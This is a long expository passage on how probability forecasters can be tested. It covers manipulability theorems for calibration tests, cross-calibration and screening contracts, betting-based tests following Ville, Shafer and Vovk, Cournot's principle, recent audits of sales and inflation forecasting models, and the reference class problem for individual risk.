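Pomatto gives an example that has nothing to do with calibration. A checker compares the forecaster with a rival who treats each of ten days as the toss of a fair coin, and so gives every one of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster passes by having given the actual sequence a higher probability than that. Someone who knows nothing can pick one sequence by lot, give it probability zero, and give each of the others 1/1,023. This person fails only if the chosen sequence occurs, which has a probability of 1/1,024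 whatever the weather does. Their forecast for the first day differs from the rival's by less than 0.001. (The test isn't even fair, since someone who correctly shared the rival's opinion would fail.)

General theorems now cover most tests anyone would think to run. They all apply to tests that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the process is. Pomatto credits Alvaro Sandroni with showing that if such a test also ends within a finite time, an ignorant forecaster can pass it on every sequence with a probability as close to 1 − ε as they like.

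Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni weakened the time condition in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008). In the tests they consider, the checker must reject a bad forecaster on some definite day, but may go on testing a good one for ever. The checker may use every forecast up to the day of rejection, including hypothetical ones, such as what the forecaster would have said on Wednesday if a wet Tuesday had been dry. The checker may not use what the forecaster would say about later days.

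Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, removed the time condition but restricted the evidence. The checker sees only the forecasts actually made, each for the next day, and the actual weather. The test must be "Borel", which roughly means that one can build it from questions about finite stretches of the record by using "and", "or" and "not" countably many times. An ignorant forecaster can pass every such test. Shmaya also proved that there are non-Borel exceptions, but the proof relies on the axiom of choice and hardly gives a test anyone could carry out. *The determinacy of infinite games with eventual perfect monitoring* (2009) supplies the step that extends the theorem to daily forecasts covering the next week, the next year or any other fixed period, so asking for forecasts further ahead doesn't help the checker either.

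*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) shows that an ignorant forecaster can be nearly sure of passing even when the checker secretly draws one of Shmaya's kind of tests at random, as long as the forecaster knows the odds of the draw. However, the forecaster cannot prepare for all such tests at once.

### Asking about weather that never came

To catch an ignorant forecaster, the checker has to ask for more information. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test can succeed if the forecaster gives the checker a complete theory before the first day, with a probability for every possible course of the weather. Their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that doesn't need this assumption.

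Pomatto explains the idea with white and black swans, but it works equally well with rain. For each theory, the checker finds a number n such that the theory gives a probability below 5 percent to the first n days all being wet and a dry day coming later. The checker rejects the theory if this happens, so a forecaster with the true theory has less than a 5 percent chance of failing.

If the theory is that rain has an independent probability of 0.7 every day, n is 9, because 0.7 to the power of 9 is about 0.04. If the theory is the opinion behind the rule of succession, the first n days are all wet with probability 1/(n + 1), and n is 20. An ignorant forecaster who picks one of these two theories at random will fail with either one if the first twenty days are wet and the next is dry. The same is true of any random choice among finitely many theories, because they all fail if a long enough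 wet spell is followed by a dry day.

To find n, the checker needs the probability that a wet spell will never end, which depends on the theory's predictions for the 22nd wet day, the 23rd and so on. If the dry day comes on day 21, those predictions concern weather that never happened. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that any test an ignorant forecaster can't pass must use predictions of this kind, which are contingent on results the checker has not seen when rejecting the theory.

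The test requires the forecaster to give, in advance, a complete distribution over everything they might learn, which Kadane doubted anyone could write down. The construction also depends on countable additivity, the rule that de Finetti refused to accept. Without that rule, someone can be sure that a dry day will come but think every day equally likely to be the first. That person gives probability 1 to "n wet days and then a dry one later" for every n, so the checker can never find a suitable n. Under countable additivity, anyone who gives some probability to endless rain must become nearly certain of it after enough wet days, which Pomatto sees as a form of faith in induction.

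A test that catches ignorant forecasters can't be guaranteed to do so by any particular date. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that under any test that is fair to experts, an ignorant forecaster can choose a number of days, however large, and be nearly sure of not failing before then. This is because a test stopped after, say, a million days is a test that decides in a finite time, and we already know that an ignorant forecaster can pass those.

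In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, the sequences on which an ignorant forecaster fails are "typical" in the topological sense that Belot used, but the paper explicitly does not claim that such a forecaster is likely to fail. Given any finite list of probability distributions over the weather, an ignorant forecaster can make rejection improbable under all of them.

Checkers can instead refuse to consider some theories, at the risk of excluding the true one. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) describes a test that needs only the forecasts actually made. If everyone agrees that the process is exchangeable, ignorant forecasters cannot pass this test at will, but they can delay rejection for as long as they like. Olszewski and Sandroni obtain a definite time limit for rejection with a stranger restriction, in which the checker considers every theory except those close to one particular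 theory.

### Testing forecasters against each other

Foster and Hart (2023) conclude that a checker looking for expertise should use the Brier score, because anyone can make the calibration error small. But what counts as a good score depends on the local weather, so the checker needs a benchmark, and the obvious one is another forecaster.

Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a test called cross-calibration, described in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019). The checker groups the days by the combination of forecasts, such as all days on which one forecaster said 0.3 and the other said 0.1, and compares each forecast with the frequency of rain in that group. A forecaster who knows the process passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. If such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant one has any chance of passing only for a topologically small set of processes.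 Repairing the record fails because the ignorant forecaster would have to match the frequencies in groups that depend on the informed forecaster's predictions. If no informed forecaster takes part, the test loses this advantage.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky rank two forecasters by the probabilities they gave to the weather that actually occurred. Suppose one always says 60 percent and the other always says 10 percent, and five of ten days are wet. The first gave this record a probability of about 0.0008 and the second about 0.000006, so the first receives 99 percent of the sum of the two probabilities and the second 1 percent. If the probability of rain was one half, both were wrong, and the ranking shows only which was less wrong. Kavaler and Smorodinsky also prove that no test can always rank the forecaster with the correct probabilities first, because two different processes can produce records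 too similar to tell apart. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) still lists as an open problem the question of which general classes of tests can identify the better informed of two agents.

Someone who knows nothing about the weather can also do well in a comparison of scores if they can see a rival's forecasts. Hart cites a method that guarantees a Brier score lower than any given rival's by the amount of the rival's calibration error. Dan was badly calibrated but sorted the days as well as Clara did, so someone who applied the method to his forecasts would in the long run score about as well as she did, using only Dan's knowledge.

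### Contracts that only some forecasters accept

A checker could also try to deter ignorant forecasters. Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a contract that pays a forecaster for a theory and imposes a larger penalty if the theory fails a test. Suppose the payment is 10, the penalty is 100, and a true theory has at most a 5 percent chance of failing. A forecaster who knows the process expects to gain at least 5. If ignorant forecasters can be 95 percent sure of passing whatever the weather does, they can also expect to gain at least 5, so they will sign too. If the test is one they cannot pass at will, their worst case is an expected loss of almost 90. But this deters only people who judge a contract by its worst case, so an ignorant optimist would still sign.

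In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) define expertise as the ability to find things out. They first show that if experts can't learn anything after signing, every contract acceptable to all experts is also acceptable to every charlatan. This is because the charlatan's beliefs are ones that some expert might hold, and a contract pays the same for the same belief.

If experts can learn, a simple contract distinguishes them from some charlatans. The forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome they think less likely, and pays a penalty if it occurs. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's example, rain has a probability of 3/4 under one possible model and 1/4 under the other, and an expert can order a study that identifies the right model with probability 3/4. Someone who thinks the models equally likely and learns nothing more will pay the penalty with probability 1/2. An expert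 who orders the study and uses its result to choose an outcome will pay it with probability 3/8.

Suppose the payment is 45, the penalty is 100 and the study costs 5. The charlatan expects to lose 5 and refuses the contract. The expert expects to gain 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5 and accepts it. Both believe in rain to degree 0.5 before the study. The contract distinguishes them by what they can do next, which measuring their present degrees of belief could not reveal.

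A charlatan whose degree of belief in rain is below 0.45 or above 0.55 will still accept the contract, because they consider one of the outcomes unlikely enough. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to all experts can deter charlatans of every opinion. The checker also needs to know roughly how much experts can learn and what learning costs them.

### What a pass is worth

A forecaster who passes by repairing the record has shown no knowledge of the weather, but the forecasts still match the frequencies the checker counted. Foster and Hart think this is useful in itself, because people can act on calibrated forecasts without first learning how to correct them. They describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was so poorly calibrated that the purchasing team had learned to buy more than its forecasts implied. When the company switched to a calibrated and much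 more accurate model, the company lost money until the team adjusted.

Olszewski and Sandroni are more cautious, noting that forecasts made to pass a particular test need only have the properties it examines and may differ greatly from those of someone who knows the process.

These forecasts are also not sincere degrees of belief. On day 6 in the table, a random draw unrelated to the weather decides whether the forecaster says 0.5 or 1, and nobody can hold both degrees of belief in rain at once. A finer scale makes this less obvious, because the draw may then decide only between 0.70 and 0.71. But the forecaster says 0.70 because it has so far rained slightly more often than forecast on days given 0.70 and slightly less often on days given 0.71, and would say the same even if the sky were clear.

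For this reason the theorems seem to matter more to someone hiring a forecaster than to someone examining an honest opinion. The desert forecaster who sincerely says 70 percent every morning fails the frequency test, as most badly mistaken people would. The record can't show that a forecaster's numbers are beliefs, but if we have other grounds for thinking so, such as bets or reports under a proper scoring rule, a pass is still some evidence that the beliefs fit the world. By June 2019, 9 percent of FiveThirtyEight's 107,962 forecasts of 10 percent had come true. Foster and Hart remark that it isn't surprising to find good calibration so often when it is so easy to achieve, though they don't suggest that such forecasters consciously hedge. They propose checking whether new errors tend to offset old ones.

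A forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the weather, so unpredictable weather doesn't excuse failing one. Foster and Hart call poor calibration one of the most embarrassing mistakes a statistician can make. But a sincere forecaster can't use the method that guarantees a pass, because that would mean announcing probabilities they don't believe.

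## Testing forecasts by betting against them

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville suggested testing probabilities by gambling against them, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk later built a theory of probability on the idea. Their gambler, the sceptic, starts with a capital of 1 in imaginary money. Each evening the forecaster announces a probability of rain for the next day, and the sceptic can bet on rain or against it at the odds this implies, or not bet at all. The next day's weather settles any bet. The sceptic may never make a bet that could take the capital below zero.

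De Finetti used bets to find out what a person believes, whereas Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, uses them to test whether weather forecasts fit the outcomes. A sceptic bets against the forecasts, and Vovk treats the sceptic's capital as a measure of how far the record has discredited them. The test needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so it works whether or not the forecaster is sincere.

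### How the capital grows

Suppose the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day and the sceptic bets as if it were 0.7. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains costs 0.50. With a capital of 1, the sceptic spends 0.40 on eight-tenths of a ticket and keeps 0.60, ending the day with 1.40 if it rains and 0.60 if it doesn't. If the sceptic stakes the same fraction every day, each wet day multiplies the capital by 1.4 and each dry day by 0.6. After 100 days, 70 of them wet, the capital is 1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰, or about 3,700. If only 50 days are wet, it is about 0.00016.

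The factor 1.4 is 0.7/0.5, and 0.6 is 0.3/0.5. The final capital is therefore the probability of the whole record under the sceptic's 0.7, divided by its probability under the forecaster's 0.5. Shafer's *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) shows that this is true in general, so choosing a bet amounts to choosing a rival forecast. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) connects the capital with the logarithmic scoring rule. For the 70 wet days and 30 dry ones, the total logarithmic penalty is 69.3 for the forecaster and 61.1 for a rival who said 0.7. The difference of 8.2 is the natural logarithm of the sceptic's capital.

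A sceptic seldom knows in advance which rival forecast to back, but can learn one from the weather. After r wet days in n, the sceptic could bet as if the next day's probability of rain were (r + 1)/(n + 2), the rule of succession. Here are the results against a forecaster who always says 0.5:

| Wet days in 100 | Capital, betting as if 0.7 | Capital, learning from the record |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.000000000007 | 427 |
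| 50 | 0.00016 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 70 | 3,745 | 427 |

The sceptic who learns makes less from 70 wet days, because it takes the early ones to find out which way to bet, but does just as well if the weather turns out dry.

Neither of these sceptics would notice if wet and dry days strictly alternated. After twenty alternating days, a third sceptic who kept separate counts for days after rain and days after dry weather would have a capital of about 4,800, while the sceptic who kept a single count would have 0.27. A sceptic may therefore have little capital only because they made the wrong bets.

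### Reading the capital

If the forecasts are right, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. This is Ville's inequality. To prove it, suppose the sceptic stops betting once the capital reaches c. Every bet is fair, so the expected capital after any number of days is still 1. The capital is never negative, so if it reached c with a probability above 1/c, the expected capital would eventually exceed 1.

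A sceptic who bets against a good forecaster can look at the capital every day and stop at any time, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is still at most 5 percent. An ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a good forecaster to 5 percent only if the checker runs it once. If the checker repeats the test on the growing record at ten equally spaced times, the chance of at least one false rejection rises to about 19 percent, and a checker who never stops testing will almost certainly reject the forecaster in the end.

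Vovk suggests reading the capital on a scale that Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, devised for a related measure of evidence:

| Sceptic's capital | Evidence against the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | None |
| 1 to 3.16 | Hardly worth mentioning |
| 3.16 to 10 | Substantial |
| 10 to 31.6 | Strong |
| 31.6 to 100 | Very strong |
| Above 100 | Decisive |

The boundaries are powers of the square root of 10, but not everyone who uses betting tests has adopted them. Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, reject a forecaster when the capital reaches 20. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, note that statisticians have not agreed on a threshold, and treat a capital of about 100 as a clear rejection.

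The scale also appears to treat a given capital as stronger evidence than Ville's inequality does. Vovk (2020) points out in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* that Jeffreys's rule of thumb makes a capital of 10 roughly equivalent to a significance level of 1 percent. Ville's inequality guarantees only that a capital of 10 has at most a 10 percent chance of arising by luck. On the other hand, it is hard to make money against a forecaster who is only slightly wrong. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses less than 3 percent of the time, but both sceptics in the earlier table lose money on 60 wet days in 100. Even a sceptic who happened to bet from the start as if the probability of rain were 0.6 would finish with a capital of only 7.5.

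### Cournot's principle

Ville's inequality is a statement about probability. If the forecasts are right, a capital of 3,700 is very unlikely but still possible, so the mathematics alone doesn't require anyone to give up the forecasts. The law of large numbers had the same limitation. To judge probabilities from a record, we need a further rule, usually Cournot's principle. Under this principle, we don't expect an event that was named in advance and has a very small probability, so if it happens, it counts against the probabilities. Vovk describes the betting test as a version of this principle in which the event named in advance is that the sceptic grows rich.

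Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace the principle to Jacob Bernoulli's book of 1713. In 1843 the French mathematician and economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot compared such events to a heavy cone balancing on its tip, which is mathematically possible but never happens. He seems to have been the first to say explicitly that probability theory gets its empirical meaning only by ruling out such events. Paul Lévy took the same view in the 1920s. He thought that equally likely cases were enough for the mathematics, but that the resulting probabilities were subjective until someone applied the principle.

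The event must be named in advance because every detailed record of the weather is extremely improbable. A literal reading of the principle could rule out every possible history, as noted in *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009). The sceptic meets this condition by placing each bet before the weather is known.

Some writers prefer a weaker principle, that improbable events happen rarely in repeated trials. Combined with Bernoulli's theorem, it implies that frequencies are usually close to probabilities. Shafer and Vovk point out that this isn't enough to estimate a probability from a record. We would also have to assume that what usually happens has happened this time, which is the stronger principle again.

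German critics such as Emanuel Czuber objected that an event can happen however small its probability. That is true, and most defenders now treat the principle as a matter of degree. *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026), for example, states that the smaller an event's probability, the more strongly we expect it not to happen.

The principle needs a threshold for how small a probability must be to count as negligible. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon set moral certainty at a probability of 9,999 in 10,000. The mathematician Émile Borel later judged a probability of one in a million negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. No theorem supports any of these figures, so the principle looks like a convention.

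Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, tries to give the principle an empirical basis. He calls an event practically certain if its frequency in a long series of trials is very close to 1, which anyone can check by running the trials. He accepts that the definition is vague and that the procedure will sometimes give the wrong answer. To trust a result, we have to assume that the procedure hasn't gone wrong this time, and this assumption seems to rely on the principle he wanted to explain.

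De Finetti thought the principle was a tautology. According to Shafer and Vovk, he agreed that people should act as if a very improbable event will not happen, but he thought that acting this way was part of what it means to give the event a tiny probability. This is reasonable advice before the event, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to keep using forecasts that gave a tiny probability to an event that has now happened.

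A convention may be acceptable here, since Einstein's test for simultaneity also depended on a stipulation and physicists could still use it. Vovk thinks forecasters should ideally say in advance what would make them admit their forecasts were poor. Since they almost never do, he offers the betting test as a default. Two checkers who choose different thresholds may reach different verdicts on the same record, but they will agree on how much money a given series of bets would have made.

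### Frequencies as a special case

Under Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster is certain that the average forecast will approach the frequency of rain. In the betting version, either the gap between the average forecast and the frequency shrinks to zero, or the sceptic who bets against the forecasts grows rich instead.

Vovk gives a strategy for a fixed number of days, N. Let S be the sum of the forecast errors so far, each of them the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus the forecast. Each evening the sceptic buys 2S/N tickets on rain, or sells them if S is negative. After any number of days, the capital is

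1 + S²/N − (sum of the squared errors)/N.

No squared error is greater than 1, so the last term never exceeds 1 and the sceptic never goes into debt. If the final gap between the frequency and the average forecast is g, then S is gN, and the sceptic finishes with at least Ng². For example, if a forecaster says 0.5 for 10,000 days and 6,000 of them are wet, the gap is 0.1 and the capital is about 101. The sceptic who learns by the rule of succession would finish with far more, over 10⁸⁵. The advantage of Vovk's strategy is that its guarantee is easy to prove.

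Like Dawid's theorem, the guarantee doesn't require independent days or a true probability of rain. *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (2026), which applies such a theorem to experiments in quantum physics, remarks that the game seems to favour nature, which moves after seeing the sceptic's bet. But even an adversary who chose the weather after seeing the bets could stop the sceptic from getting rich only by keeping the frequency of rain close to the average forecast.

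For an endless series, the sceptic can divide the initial capital among many accounts. Each day's error e multiplies the money in the first account by 1 + e/2, in the second by 1 + e/4, in the third by 1 + e/8, and so on. A matching set of accounts bets the other way. In an account that bets the fraction ε, the logarithm of the growth after n days is at least nε(g − ε), where g is the gap in the direction of the bet. If the gap keeps returning to a value above 2ε, that account grows beyond any limit. The sceptic doesn't have to know the size or direction of the gap, because one of the accounts will bet a small enough fraction in the right direction.

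The sceptic can apply a selection rule by betting only on the days it selects, so every frequency test of this kind has a betting version. Some betting tests, however, have no frequency version. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.5 + 0.4/√n on day n and the forecaster always says 0.5. The average error tends to zero under every selection rule that keeps selecting days, so the forecaster passes. If the sceptic bets on the shrinking difference, their wealth will still, with probability 1, grow without limit, though very slowly. Dawid therefore calls the betting test more incisive than calibration. But if the difference were 0.4/n, the sum of its squares would be finite, and by the condition Dawid gives, no test that relies on events of probability 1 could separate the two sets of probabilities, which would be practically the same on later days.

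Vovk proves a similar result about decisions. Suppose someone's daily losses are between 0 and 1, and for 10,000 days they always choose the option with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast. If another rule that uses no knowledge of the future would have reduced their losses by at least 0.1 per day, then the sceptic has a betting strategy that would have turned 1 into about 270,000. So if the sceptic can't grow rich by betting against the forecasts, people lose little by using them to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

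Ignorant forecasters can also pass betting tests. The sceptic who uses the rule of succession is in effect making a rival forecast every evening, and a forecaster who announces the same number keeps the sceptic's capital at 1 for ever. More generally, Shmaya's theorem implies that if the sceptic follows a known rule and rejects the forecaster when the capital reaches 100, someone who knows nothing about the weather can be about 99 percent sure of passing. But Vovk's sceptic doesn't have to follow a rule, and a forecaster can't prepare for bets the sceptic invents along the way.

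### Forecasters who keep disagreeing

Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 every day and another gives 0.7. A sceptic who bets against both in separate games, starting each with a capital of 1, is sure to discredit at least one of them if the disagreement lasts. Dawid, who had derived a version of this result from calibration, named it Jeffreys's law. Vovk's version also shows how quickly this happens.

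The sceptic bets as if the probability of rain lay between the two forecasts, 0.5 and 0.7. The sceptic multiplies the two probabilities of rain and takes the square root, √0.35, or about 0.592. The same calculation for dry weather gives √0.15, or about 0.387. These add up to 0.979, so the sceptic divides each by 0.979 and bets as if the probability of rain were 0.604. On a wet day the sceptic wins against the forecaster who said 0.5 and loses to the one who said 0.7, and on a dry day the reverse happens. Either way, the geometric mean of the two capitals (the square root of their product) rises by a factor of 1/0.979. After 200 days it is about 71 times its starting value, whatever the weather has been.

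| Wet days in 200 | Capital against 0.5 | Capital against 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.012 | 430,000 |
| 120 | 56 | 91 |
| 140 | 270,000 | 0.019 |

The larger of the two capitals is at least the geometric mean, so the evidence against at least one forecaster is very strong on Jeffreys's scale after 200 days and decisive after 217. With 120 wet days, the evidence counts against both forecasters, as it should if the frequency of rain is 0.6.

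Smaller disagreements take much longer to settle. If the forecasts are 0.50 and 0.51, the geometric mean takes about 92,000 days, or 250 years, to reach 100. But forecasters this close tend to succeed or fail together. Vovk shows that if, after 200 days, one sceptic has reached 10,000 against the forecaster who says 0.50, another could have reached at least 96 against the one who says 0.51.

Forecasters may disagree because they have different information. Ben said 0.3 every day, while Clara said 0.1 on half the days and 0.5 on the rest, and both were perfectly calibrated. A sceptic who used Clara's forecasts to bet against Ben would have finished the 100 days with about 26,000. This discredits 0.3 as a forecast for someone who knows what Clara knew, but it doesn't show that Ben made poor use of what he knew. Similarly, Anna's losses to a bookmaker who had seen the next day's weather didn't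 show that her beliefs were incoherent.

### Sequential tests in 2025 and 2026

Antonov and colleagues audited Chronos-2, a large general-purpose forecasting model, using sceptics with different information about daily sales at 1,115 Rossmann shops. Each forecast was a figure that sales should stay at or below on a given share of days, such as 70 percent. For shares near the middle of the range, a sceptic who saw only how often sales had stayed below the earlier figures rarely reached a capital of 20. Sceptics who also knew which days had promotions, or which were Saturdays, reached it at far more shops because they found errors that cancelled out over the whole record.

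A sceptic who can't see the relevant fact may have no way to catch a bad forecaster, though they are also unlikely to accuse a good one. Antonov and colleagues prove that if the forecasts are calibrated relative to what the sceptic knows, the expected logarithm of the sceptic's capital never rises above zero, however wrong the forecasts look to someone better informed. But a sceptic who follows many features can take longer to catch a bad forecaster than one who watches only the useful feature, because finding that feature takes time.

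Grob and colleagues tested nine models' monthly forecasts of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Each forecast gave a probability to every possible range of inflation. If the forecasts are calibrated, actual inflation should fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution a tenth of the time. The sceptic bet that the forecasts would keep departing from these frequencies in the same way as before.

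One of the American models summarises many economic series by a few common trends. Its one-month forecasts passed a conventional test over the whole period with a p-value of 0.97, which is no evidence against calibration. But the sceptic's capital had reached about 10,000 during the 1990s, when the forecasts were too spread out. In the early 2000s they became too narrow, and the two errors largely cancelled over the whole period. The sceptic then lost money by continuing to bet that the forecasts were too spread out. Grob and colleagues stress that this loss did not mean the forecasts had improved.

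The capital bet against the same model's one-month forecasts for the euro area stayed near 1 until late 2022, then rose to about ten million because the forecasts had understated uncertainty during the surge in inflation. The conventional test again found no fault in the forecasts.

The sceptic did less well with forecasts several months ahead. These overlap, since the forecaster makes each new forecast before knowing how the previous one turned out. For twelve-month forecasts, the sceptic has to play twelve separate games, each with a twelfth of the data, and barely detected some errors that a conventional test found.

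When forecasts of a single event change from day to day, a sceptic can also bet on the changes. In Vovk's version, the sceptic can buy a ticket on Friday's rain at Wednesday's price of 0.3 and sell it on Thursday at 0.5. This trade is fair if the next forecast equals the present one on average, which is the condition Wilkinson and Ferro test.

Sceptics can also bet on which of two forecasters is better. *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) compares several ways of doing this with the Brier penalty. In one simulation, only one forecaster knew the latest observation. An earlier method needed an assumption about where the true probability lay between the two forecasts, whereas the newer procedures base their bets on past differences in penalty. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that a sceptic can test a whole family of rules at once by playing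 a separate game against each and reporting only the smallest capital. The family is therefore discredited only if the sceptic has grown rich against every rule in it.

### Can a tested forecast become objective?

Even if forecasters who survive long testing must come to agree, Vovk accepts only some of the probabilities they agree on as objective. He calls a probability impersonal if it comes from a written rule that anyone can apply without asking its author. When it is clear where such a rule applies, and the rule has survived serious attempts to bet against it, he thinks its probabilities are close to objective.

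One of his examples is the inheritance of red-green colour blindness. If the father has normal vision and the mother carries the gene but is not colour-blind herself, the rule gives a son a probability of 1/2 of being colour-blind and a daughter a probability of 0. A sceptic can bet on each birth at these odds. Tickets on a colour-blind daughter cost nothing, so the birth of just one would make the sceptic infinitely rich. His other examples are fair coins, dice and roulette wheels, and the probabilities of quantum computing.

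Vovk doesn't extend this to personal probabilities, or even to those that a group of people share. He considers them too unstable to be called objective, because illness or a new enthusiasm, for example, can suddenly make a person's forecasts worse. A forecaster has an excellent record if a sceptic has bet against the forecasts for ten years without getting rich, but that forecaster may reason differently tomorrow.

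Even the genetic rule is objective only relative to certain information. A sceptic who saw the result of a DNA test before each birth would quickly grow rich by betting against a probability of 1/2. Dawid accepts this, and sees no contradiction in believing that with enough information every probability would be 0 or 1, while using probabilities in between for the information people have.

A written rule can also fail suddenly. Grob and colleagues' models are impersonal in Vovk's sense, since a computer calculates every forecast from published data by a fixed procedure. In the euro area, the sceptic found no evidence against one group, which predicts several economic series together from their recent values, during the years of stable inflation. In 2021 and 2022 the sceptic's capital rose extremely fast. Vovk could reply that nobody had said clearly enough where these models applied, but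 it would have been hard to say this before the surge. The genetic rule seems to be reliable mainly because inheritance works the same way from year to year. Writing a rule down has the more modest benefit of letting many sceptics test it on different data, including data from long before anyone wrote it.

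## Judging a single forecast of a single event

A sceptic who can bet on only one event has little chance of discrediting the forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.3, a ticket that pays 1 if it happens costs 0.30. A sceptic who starts with 1 can buy at most 3.33 tickets, and so can't finish with more than 3.33. For a forecast of p, the limit is 1/p if the event happens and 1/(1 − p) if it doesn't.

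| Forecast | Most the sceptic can have if the event happens | Most the sceptic can have if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 |

A capital of 3.3 barely counts as "substantial" evidence on Jeffreys's scale, and the sceptic gets that much only by staking everything on the event beforehand. The sceptic can reach 100 only if the forecast was 0.01 or less. The sceptic must also have chosen that forecast in advance, because if someone correctly gives each of 300 events a 1 percent chance, about three of them should happen.

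Three days after announcing the death of Osama bin Laden in 2011, President Obama told an interviewer that the raid had been "a 55/45 situation", since nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid asks whether the outcome justified the 55 percent. Neither outcome would have been strong evidence for or against that number. Since bin Laden was there, a sceptic betting at the odds it implied could have multiplied the stake by at most 1/0.55, or 1.8. If he had been somewhere else, the most would have been 1/0.45, or 2.2.

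A single event is also a poor way to choose between two forecasters. Suppose one said 0.9 and the other 0.6. If the event happens, that outcome favours the first by only 1.5 to 1. Someone who was sure that one of them had the right number, but had no idea which, would then be 60 percent confident in the first. If the event doesn't happen, that outcome favours the second by 4 to 1. Even if such events happen 90 percent of the time, it would typically take about 20 of them for the odds in favour of the first forecaster to reach 100 to 1.

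### Two calibrated doctors

Looking at similar cases can give more evidence about a single forecast, but somebody has to decide which cases are similar. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. Of the 100 who carry a certain gene, 40 fall ill, and of the other 900, 90 do. One doctor tells every patient that the risk is 13 percent. Another tells carriers 40 percent and everyone else 10 percent.

Like Ben and Clara with their rain forecasts, both doctors are perfectly calibrated, since 130 of the 1,000 patients fall ill. Yet they give every patient different probabilities. One tells Eva, who carries the gene, that her chance of falling ill is 13 percent, and the other tells her it is 40 percent.

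Knowing more than the first doctor does not make the second doctor right, because a third doctor could take still more into account. Suppose that 50 of the carriers have a mother who had the disease, and that 25 of those carriers fall ill, as do 15 of the other 50. Eva's mother was healthy, so a third doctor who asks about mothers will tell Eva 30 percent and will also be calibrated. Each group from which a doctor takes a frequency is a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one for Eva is the reference class problem.

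The classes may also overlap without either containing the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a puzzle about a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99 percent if we go by the whole crowd, 10 percent if we go by the Scouts and 33 percent if we go by the Canadians. In this case, we can work out from the counts that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be in both groups, and only Alfred is. If eleven people had paid, we could not work out from the counts whether he did, and the three frequencies would still disagree.

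Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes forecasts for many people. If two sets of forecasts often differ a good deal, checking outcomes for the people they disagree about will show that at least one set is wrong. The first doctor gives carriers a 13 percent chance and the second gives them 40, so whatever the true frequency, at least one doctor must be wrong by 13.5 points or more. Here the frequency is 40 percent, so the first doctor is wrong by 27 points. Changing that doctor's forecasts for carriers to 40 percent lowers the Brier score, and the checker can then look for another group on which the doctors disagree. Each correction of a sizeable disagreement lowers the score further, and the score can't go below zero, so the process has to end. In their illustration, about 34,000 cases are enough to bring two fairly accurate models to within 5 points of each other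 for 95 percent of people.

That is useful for a hospital choosing between two computer models, but Eva may be among the remaining 5 percent. Roth and Tolbert accept that no amount of data solves the problem for one person.

### From the group to the patient

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in *The New York Times* that she had had a preventive double mastectomy because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene. She said her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman". According to Dawid's *On Individual Risk*, the number appears to come from the website of Myriad Genetics, which gave people with a mutation in BRCA1 or the related gene BRCA2 risks of "up to 87%" by the age of 70. If so, it was the highest in a range of group frequencies, and Dawid asks whether Jolie or her doctors were right to treat it as her own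 risk.

Someone who defines probability by frequency could apply the group's rate to Jolie only if she were like the other women in every relevant way. If probability is a degree of belief, exchangeability is enough, which is a much weaker condition. A doctor who knows only that Eva carries the gene, and has no reason to distinguish her from the other carriers, should give her a probability close to 40 percent. But exchangeability depends on what the doctor knows. Once the doctor learns that Eva's mother was healthy, Eva is no longer exchangeable with the other carriers.

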